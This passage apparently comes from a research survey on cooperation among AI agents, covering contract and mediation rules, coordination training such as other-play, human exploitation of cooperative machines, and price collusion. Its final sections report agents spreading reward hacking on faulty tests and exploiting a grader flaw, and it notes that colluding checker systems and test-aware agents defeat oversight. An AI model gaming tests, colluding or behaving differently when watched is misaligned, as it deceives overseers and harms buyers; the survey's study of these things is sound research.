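Within any group, agents that pay less end up with more, as long as some savings can survive. Qwen3-235B therefore tended to take over in a simulation where agents in a single group of six copied whichever member earned more. At 90% risk, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met varied partners, selection instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

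### What newer models do

Other tests from the second half of 2026 don't show a general shift towards free-riding. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports on eleven models in a repeated public-goods game. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and only one contributed less. This pattern differs from that of o1-mini and from that of people, who usually start fairly high and then contribute less.

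*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to how their partner played than models without reasoning did. These three models cooperated every time when cooperating was best for everyone.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the most recent evidence, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol acted roughly as if it were maximizing the sum of both agents' credits. It gave its partner's credits more weight when its actions were public, so its cooperation seems to come partly from concern for the other agent and partly from strategy.

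The agent seemed to cooperate for some reason other than expecting a copy of itself to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models their partner was similar to them could make them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that getting them to cooperate this way became very difficult in a public-goods game with more than two players.

### Four rules that make cooperation pay

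A designer who controls every agent could give them a shared reward, so that no agent loses by cooperating. Agents with different principals may never accept a shared reward, but they might accept rules that make cooperation benefit each of them. Tewolde and colleagues compare four such rules, all of which let each agent pursue its own payoff. The first Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, shows how the rules work.

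With *repetition*, the same players meet again, and nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average, and the players' strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 × 5 = 15 on average. A player who always defects instead earns 4 in the first round and then 1 in each of four more rounds on average, or 8 in total. This strategy can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one third.

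*Reputation* serves the same purpose when partners change. Each agent sees its new partner's record, cooperates if the record is good and defects if it is bad. But an agent that punishes a defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record. To judge it fairly, the next partner also has to know whom it defected against.

*Mediation* lets players hand their choice to a third party that has announced its plan in advance. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Delegating is then never worse than defecting. If Ann delegates, Bob gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If Ann defects, Bob gets 1 either way.

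A *contract* moves payoffs between the players without changing the total. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.

| | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 3, 3 | 0 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 1, 1 |
| With the contract | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields more than defecting, 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 has this effect. With a payment of exactly 2, each player receives the pair's average payoff.

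In the milder Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium with a payment of 2, because a lone cooperator would get 2 but could get 2.5 by defecting too. A payment of 3 removes that equilibrium, since a lone cooperator then gets 3 and a lone defector gets 1. A contract can therefore succeed where sharing the total fails, because it can leave the defector with less than an equal share.

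### How well do the rules work?

Tewolde and colleagues tested these rules with five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, in every combination of partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed terms, and the group then voted on the proposals. A winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

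The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what agents get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

| Rule | All models equally common | After users switch to higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
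| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst, and showing agents more history didn't help. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Contracts did best partly because a single good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

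The last column is encouraging because competition without rules usually drives out cooperators. Part of the improvement comes from removing models such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating was the best choice. Real users may be slower to abandon a weak model.

Cobben and colleagues got a different ranking when they tested six models on scenarios with five rules added to the prompts. A mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. Studies use the terms "mediator" and "contract" for different designs. In this one, the mediator privately recommended an action to each side, so some of its success may come from models' willingness to follow suggestions. The contracts fixed players' actions and involved no payments.

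In Chicken, contracts and non-binding messages made outcomes worse. Models often held firm once they were told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which both held firm rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Holding firm is the best reply to someone who will give way, so a promise to give way can be worse than making no promise if it only invites the other side to take advantage.

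### Do rules make a shared goal unnecessary?

Tewolde and colleagues give a good reason to prefer rules that make cooperation profitable over prosocial instructions and training: the rules don't depend on the goodwill of users and developers. Instructions and training work only if users and developers choose to apply them, and each may gain by sending a more selfish agent.

A theorem shows that each rule can make an outcome an equilibrium if that outcome is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, future rounds must be likely enough, and the proof for reputation assumes that agents see the records of past partners too. But the theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria. In all four dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and, where there is a contract, to reject it.

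When the game is repeated, the remaining problem is a Stag Hunt. For example, players might choose between always defecting and cooperating until someone defects, with an 80% chance of another round.

| Game | Both choose conditional cooperation | Only one does | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Prisoner's Dilemma | 15, 15 | 4 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector | 5, 5 |
| Milder version | 15, 15 | 10 for the cooperator, 14 for the defector | 12.5, 12.5 |

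By the threshold formula for the Stag Hunt, conditional cooperation is the better choice in the first game if the partner is at least 12.5% likely to choose it too. In the second, milder game, the partner has to be at least 71% likely to do so. The rule makes cooperation stable in both games, but a cautious agent would still defect in the second.

Mediation and contracts make the choice easier because, in these examples, an agent that delegates or accepts a contract loses nothing if its partner refuses. Some kinds of contract also rule out every equilibrium with a poor total payoff, though they can divide the gains very unequally. The gains were already uneven in CoopEval. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Principals with different welfare functions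 could therefore disagree over the terms of a contract that benefits them all. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments and something of value that the agents can transfer.

Rules can therefore replace a shared goal when they make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do, as the contract in the worked example does once both players have accepted it. Repetition and reputation don't do this, and agents can't be relied on to find the better equilibrium by themselves. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find it when Tewolde and colleagues had them play the Stag Hunt.

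Team reasoning has a smaller role here than in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that asks what "we" should do no longer has to make a sacrifice, because conditional cooperation is already a best reply to a partner that also cooperates conditionally. Even a selfish principal could accept an agent that reasons this way, given enough evidence that the agent's partners would too.

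## Can a team-minded agent rely on partners it did not train with?

Agents that train together gather plenty of evidence about each other, but it may help little when they meet a stranger. Engineers often train cooperative agents by *self-play*, in which one learning process controls every agent and improves their joint result. The agents adapt closely to each other, even when a choice is arbitrary. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that robots that learn this way whether to swerve left or right would crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

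*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows the harm such a convention can do in a small game where both players always get the same payoff.

| | Partner's first action | Partner's second action | Partner's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second action | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

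In self-play, agents do best when both take the first action or both take the second. The payoffs favor neither, so some training runs settle on the first action and others on the second. When agents from separate runs meet, they get 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. The third action would have given them 1 with any partner, but agents trained in self-play don't choose it because they can get 2 with the partner they trained with.

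### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how designers who can't confer should train agents that must cooperate when they first meet. In their main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine, so with a stranger it earns about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out. Bardsley and colleagues' four-option game has the same structure, and in both games a team reasoner who allows for a mismatch would choose the lower-paying option.

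Other-play builds this reasoning into training:

1. The designer lists the game's *symmetries*, which are the ways of relabeling actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry.
2. In every training episode, each agent gets its own random relabeling. One agent's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7.
3. The agents then learn from the shared reward as usual.

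An agent that favors lever 3 now matches its partner only one time in nine. The relabeling never moves the 0.9 lever, so the agents learn to pull it. In the three-action game, other-play swaps the first two actions at random. Each of those two actions then has an average reward of 0, so the agents learn to take the third.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. The card colors are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. For each training method, the researchers trained 12 agents separately and then paired them with each other.

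| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One used a color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-play removed many of these codes, but so did the prediction task, which researchers had designed specifically for Hanabi. The task trained agents to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

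Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, which is hard outside simple games, and it can still leave several policies tied. Suppose two agents choose between two equal levers twice in a row and happen to match the first time. They could both repeat their choice or both switch. Both plans work equally well however the levers are shuffled, so other-play gives the agents no basis for choosing one. *A New Formalism* adds a shared rule for breaking such ties, but designers who have never met would have to agree on that rule too. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents trained to avoid conventions also have trouble with partners that use them.

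### Randomness in place of a list of symmetries

Forkel and colleagues found a way to avoid arbitrary conventions without listing any symmetries. Designers often give agents a small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of their choices, to keep them exploring. Forkel and colleagues prove that if this bonus is large enough, learning leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The proof applies to idealized learners that store a separate preference for every situation.

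In the three-action game, the bonus needs a weight between 1 and 1.2. At 1.2, each agent takes the third action about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. After training, the designer has each agent always take its most likely action, so both choose the third and get 1.

In Hanabi, a bonus weight of only 0.05 gave nearly perfect coordination between separately trained agents, better than the earlier specialized methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the training runs agree made them agree on a very poor policy. The same could happen in the climbing game, where a very large bonus would keep both agents acting almost at random, leading them to agree on the outcome worth 5 instead of the one worth 11.

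### Partners that leave the work to others

Agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners because one of them learned in training to let its partner do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which agents share a reward but each has its own effort deducted from its payoff. In one example, both agents get 1 if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4. A pair that trains together can settle on one worker and one idler, for a total of 1.6. If half of all agents have learned to work and half to idle, a quarter of random pairs consist of two idlers and earn nothing, and the average total is 1.1. If all agents always worked, every pair would total 1.2, which is higher despite the duplicated effort because no pair would leave the job undone.

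Qu and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent against an imagined partner that lets it down. An adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's payoff, but it pays a penalty for departing from what the real partner does. The agent values its policy *x* at

the minimum, over imagined partners *p*, of *U*(*x*, *p*) + (1/τ) × (distance of *p* from the real partner),

where *U* is the agent's expected payoff and τ is its risk aversion. When τ is close to 0, departures cost the adversary so much that the agent in effect trusts its partner. When τ is large, the agent prepares for the worst. An idler does badly in this kind of training because the adversary can simply stop working.

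In symmetric two-player games, enough risk aversion removes every equilibrium in which the agents' effort costs differ by more than a chosen amount. This guarantees equal effort but not high effort. Qu and colleagues prove a result about high effort for a narrower class of games, in which the shared reward depends on the sum of everyone's actions. For example, two robots push an object with a target total force of 1. The shared reward is minus half the squared difference from that target, and each robot also loses half the square of its own force. Ordinary self-interested robots push with a force of 1/3 each, though both would do better at 0.4. With a fixed amount of randomness in their choices, a τ of 1 brings the average force to exactly 0.4. As τ approaches 2, the average rises past this optimum towards 0.5.

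Caution helps in these games because an agent's effort is worth more when its partner slacks. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag is worth less when the partner doesn't join, which is why the most risk-averse teams in Gonzales and colleagues' experiment settled for hunting hare. A designer therefore has to know which kind of task the agents will face.

The experiments mostly used tasks in which caution should help. In a simplified version of Overcooked, all 30 pairs trained by a standard method ended up with one agent that avoided moving. Risk-averse pairs shared the work, scored higher and maintained their scores with new partners. In groups of ten, risk-averse warehouse robots that had trained in groups of four also delivered more than standard ones. In a game of tag, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse than standard ones with their training partners, but their scores dropped much less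 with unfamiliar partners.

Qu and colleagues also had small Qwen language models debate school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models got right rose from 71.0% to 84.8% in one pairing of models of different sizes, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in the other five pairings. Risk-averse agents more often persuaded a mistaken partner of the right answer. These results are better evidence about resisting bad advice than about free-riding.

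An agent can also learn about its partner during the game. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, use one language model to predict the partner's next move from the moves so far and another to predict what will happen. The agent uses both to simulate possible futures and picks the most promising action. In Overcooked, it generally did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a varied population did, and more computing time improved its play. But the agent needs time to watch its partner, which a single high-stakes meeting doesn't allow.

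### People take advantage of cooperative machines

An agent that always does its part can coordinate with anyone who shares its goal, but a partner with other goals can exploit it.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people would exploit AI agents that cooperate. In their first four experiments, 1,013 participants each played one game once, for money, knowing whether they faced a person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In their version of the Trust Game, both players got 30 points if the first player didn't trust the second. If the first player did, the second could either repay the trust, which gave both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

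| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust Game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated less with AI than with other people in games where defecting on a cooperator earned more points. In the Stag Hunt, where it earned fewer, the difference was not statistically significant. Mistrust doesn't explain the gap, since people expected about as much cooperation from AI as from other people. The Stag Hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly wanted to beat the machine, because defecting on a cooperator there would still have put them ahead of their partner.

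The result for the second player in the Trust Game is by far the strongest. It held up when Karpus and colleagues described the AI differently, including when they said it earned money for an institution. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken were only just significant, and the one in Chicken weakened in later experiments. A ninth experiment, with 326 people, used a new game in which the partner takes a risk purely to be kind. Of those who could return the kindness, 43% did so for a person and 22% for an AI agent. People also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI.

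Karpus and colleagues suggest that people see a machine's cooperation as the product of its programming. If the machine gave nothing up, people have no sacrifice to repay, and making an agent more generous would not make them more willing to treat it as part of "us".

The pattern differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares how 600 people in Japan played the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with how 604 Americans played them in the earlier study.

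| Game and country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust Game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed, so the paper goes too far in describing exploitation as absent in Japan. The evidence supports a smaller effect in Japan than in the United States in the Trust Game, though not clearly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The data from both countries predate ChatGPT, so people may treat AI agents differently now.

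In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) used language-model agents that could talk. In each round, the 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers instructed some agents to help their partner, some to maximize their own payoff, and some to balance their own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

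| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the participant broke | Agreements the AI partner broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Overall, people cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, and significantly less with the cooperative agents. Wang and colleagues found that occasional broken promises were associated with more human cooperation. The broken promises may not have caused the increase, because the three kinds of agent also differed in what they wrote. A cleaner test would change only how often a fair agent breaks its promises. The results still count against the simplest design for a team-minded agent, which is to cooperate whatever the partner does.

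### When the partner might be using AI

AI can affect cooperation even when people make all the final decisions. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) compared 81 people in groups where nobody could use AI with 80 people who couldn't use it themselves but knew that others in their group might.

All of them played two games in groups of four. In the public-goods game, average contributions fell from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens out of 20 (22%) when others might be using AI. In the weak-link game, where the group's lowest effort determines the return, average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours out of 20 (18%). The researchers had expected effort to rise in the weak-link game because AI advice would help people see that everyone does best when all give full effort.

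Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI, and in the weak-link game they expected less effort from the others. But the share of people who matched what others did hardly changed, so participants seem to have remained about as willing to cooperate if others did. The change was mainly in what they expected the others to do or approve of. The effects are only modestly significant, and each person played each game only once.

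Earlier evidence suggests that people expect language models to play rationally and cooperatively (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*). Atella-Suri and Kube add that participants in that experiment chose actions closer to equilibrium when they faced a language model. The two findings are compatible, because a player can think a model is rational without being sure which of several equilibria it will choose.

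It is reasonable for an agent to be unsure what an unfamiliar partner will do. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each for advice on the weak-link game, in which payoffs depend on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort in 81 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended full effort in 95. If all four players follow Gemini's usual advice, each gets 32 coins. If one follows ChatGPT's instead, the other three get nothing, although they could have had 20 each by making no effort.

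### What could assure one agent about another?

Sugden's team reasoner avoids exploitation by waiting for evidence that the others will do their part. Promises are poor evidence, since selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment reached agreements almost as often as cooperative ones, then broke most of them. Artificial agents would have to look for better evidence in a partner's track record, a shared origin, or the partner's code or policy.

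A track record would have exposed the selfish agents quickly, but it gives less protection against a partner that behaves well while little is at stake. Suppose half of all partners always cooperate. The others cooperate nine times in ten when the stakes are low and always defect when they are high. After ten low-stakes rounds of cooperation, the chance that a partner is reliable is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 74%.

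In the milder Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates expects to do better than under mutual defection only if this chance is above 5/6, which takes 16 rounds to reach. If unreliable partners never slip when the stakes are low, no number of low-stakes rounds is enough.

A good record may also not carry over to new partners. The self-play agents in Hanabi averaged almost 24 points with their training partners and 2.5 with others. Even an accurate record helps only if agents know how to interpret it, and reputation was the weakest of the four rules Tewolde and colleagues tested. A principal can also replace the model or instructions behind a trusted name.

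Shared origin has more evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. Those same Hanabi agents failed with others trained by the same method. With a strong entropy bonus, separately trained agents coordinated almost perfectly, so success depends on whether the method leads every run to the same convention. The self-play agent that scored 9.15 with people averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Agents with a shared origin can therefore work well together without working any better with outsiders.

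Agents with a common origin may fail together, as Anthropic's agents did when they all defected at once. Copies of one model can serve different principals, whose instructions may matter more than the shared model. A claim of shared origin is also easy to fake, as Del Giudice and colleagues showed by shuffling model names.

The case for inspecting partners is mostly theoretical. In a program equilibrium, players cooperate because they can read each other's code. But a trained agent's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned parameters, and reading them doesn't show what the agent will do in a new situation. With a language-model agent, a partner would also need to see its instructions, which its principal may have good reasons to keep private.

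A more practical check is to run both policies together in simulation first. Researchers already do this when they pair separately trained agents, and Hu and colleagues treat success in such tests as a necessary condition for playing well with people. It isn't sufficient, as the self-play agent's scores of 20.99 and 9.15 show. Even one of the other-play agents still used a private code, in which a hint of any color told the partner to play the fifth card. A simulation also covers only the situations its designers thought of, and an agent that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently afterward.

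Inspection can also expose an agent to exploitation. Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents would accept more than one division of the gains, so a partner that could read their code would have good reason to insist on the division it prefers. A principal might therefore want to prove that its agent cooperates with cooperators without revealing the worst terms the agent would accept.

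## What can a well-coordinated team of agents do to outsiders?

Agents that trust each other can also cooperate against outsiders. Shared rewards and contracts depend on what the group's members get, so they don't stop them from gaining at outsiders' expense.

### Two sellers and their buyers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) models two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to supply, with a separate AI agent setting each seller's price. It uses a standard model of demand, in which a higher price sends some buyers to the other seller and leads others to buy nothing. Both sellers charge 1.473 if each sets the most profitable price given what the other charges, and 1.925 if they maximize their joint profit.

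The table shows the results per potential buyer at these two prices. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay, calculated with a formula from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026).

| | Both charge 1.925 | One charges 1.925, the other 1.473 | Both charge 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's profit | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118 for the dearer, 0.368 for the cheaper | 0.223, 0.223 |
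| Joint profit | 0.675 | 0.486 | 0.446 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.327 | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| Joint profit plus buyers' surplus | 1.002 | 1.076 | 1.161 |

The sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means charging the high price. When both cooperate, their joint profit rises by 0.229 and buyers lose 0.388.

A shared reward makes things worse for buyers. If both agents train on joint profit, each does better by charging the high price, whatever the other does. Neither agent gains by undercutting the other, so buyers lose the competition that protected them.

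Adding buyers to the welfare function reverses the ranking, as the last row shows. The team prefers the lower of these two prices once a unit of buyers' surplus counts for more than about 0.59 units of profit, so buyers don't need equal weight. If the team gives them equal weight and can set any price, it will charge exactly 1 and make no profit.

Requiring that buyers benefit too may not protect them, because whether they benefit depends on the baseline. Even at a price of 1.925, buyers get 0.327, more than the 0 they would get by not buying. To protect them, the baseline would have to be what they get under competition.

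### When is cooperation collusion?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion ordinarily means secretive cooperation that harms someone else. It is *explicit* if the parties communicate and *tacit* if they don't. Hammond and colleagues point out that this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate in unfamiliar ways, and that a simple pricing program may have no intention to collude.

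The usual examples of collusion involve firms that have an incentive to compete but would gain by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues also include cases in which the agents' interests already align and their joint goal is one that people don't want. A team with a shared reward is in this position, because its members have no rivalry to overcome. Collusion also matters for safety methods that use one AI system to check another, since these work only if the two systems don't cooperate.

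Agents can overcharge even without a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from German gas stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Lee tested small language models in markets with four sellers. Each agent had to maximize its own firm's profit and couldn't communicate with the others. On a scale from competitive profit (0%) to the most the sellers could earn together (100%), groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents 72%, and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT-5 nano agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit, which also hurt buyers.

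Mixing models does not reliably protect buyers. A mix of two Gemini agents and two Claude agents reached 92%, leaving buyers with a surplus of 0.35, compared with 1.02 under competition. With one agent of each model, the sellers reached only 2% and buyers kept 0.98.

Collusion may raise prices less when there are more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that valued future profits charged 36% above the competitive price in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five.

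### Do agents favor their own group?

Pricing agents harm buyers because it is profitable. Agents might also treat outsiders worse simply because they are outsiders. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the *minimal-group task*, which psychologists use to study this bias. Researchers randomly assign people to meaningless groups and ask them to divide resources between a member of their own group and a member of another.

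*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* adapts this task for 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spend ten rounds dividing points between one member of each group. Each agent then divides ten more points between two candidates, one from each group. In one of two versions, the agent can also keep points for itself. Favoritism is the points an agent gives its own group's candidate minus the points it gives the other candidate.

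In some runs, the researcher replaced the ten rounds with a scripted history. The last four columns show favoritism after these histories, when agents could keep points.

| Model | Label only, can't keep points | Label only, can keep points | Groups had favored themselves | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favored the other | Groups had favored themselves, but own candidate was stingy and the other generous |
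|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

(The label columns show how much favoritism the label adds.)

A group label alone has little effect once an agent has to give something up to favor its group. The agent is influenced much more by what it has seen its group do, and in most models this also affects how it treats strangers with a group label. Favoritism nearly disappeared when everyone had shared equally, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favored the other group. Most models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, but the four smallest OpenAI models preferred the group member.

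The agents' behavior therefore seems to come more from copying their group than from loyalty to it. A designer can use this by making sure new agents see outsiders treated fairly. It also means a good result in a new group may not last. GPT-6 Astra shared equally in almost every live decision but favored its own group after seeing others do so. The size of the effect is uncertain, since rewording the prompt eliminated the effect of live history in GPT-4.1 mini.

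*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry between teams increases cooperation. Six agents running on the same small model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two cooperators scored 3 each, two defectors scored 1 each, and a lone defector scored 5 while the cooperator scored 0. In the first condition, everyone played everyone else for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher team score, and agents played only their rivals. In the third, they also played their teammates and pursued both personal and team scores. Each condition ran five times per model.

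| Model | Cooperation without teams | Cooperation in teams, playing rivals only | Cooperation in teams, playing rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that rivalry and repeated play together promote cooperation, at least in Qwen3 and Phi-4. But only the third condition gave agents teammates. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total from 5 to 6 if the teammate also cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects, so an agent pursuing the team score should cooperate even without rivals. Most of the extra cooperation came from matches between teammates. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would need a condition in which teammates play each other for a team score but have no rivals.

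Agents also cooperated more on the first move, before they knew whom they were playing. Qwen3's rate was 39% in the third condition and 27% in the first. The same explanation could apply here, because two of each agent's five opponents were now teammates.

The second column is more informative about outsiders. Phi-4 cooperated less with rivals when it had a team than with everyone when it had no team. Qwen3's cooperation hardly changed, and Cogito's increased, though Cogito also understood the game least well. Results from three small models aren't enough to establish a general pattern.

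### Cheating that spreads

If agents copy what their group does, one agent's bad behavior can spread through the team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a particular test. An agent could stay honest by handing in working code and accepting one failure, or by flagging the test as wrong.

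Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
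| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the spread of cheating isn't inevitable.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

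Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

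Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

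In a Google DeepMind case quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open problems when one of them found a flaw that nobody had planted in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. This raised their score from 52% to 100% without any matching progress on the problems.

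Examples from real groups don't always show how much agents influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines one incident in which agents probably found the message board where others shared exploits only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

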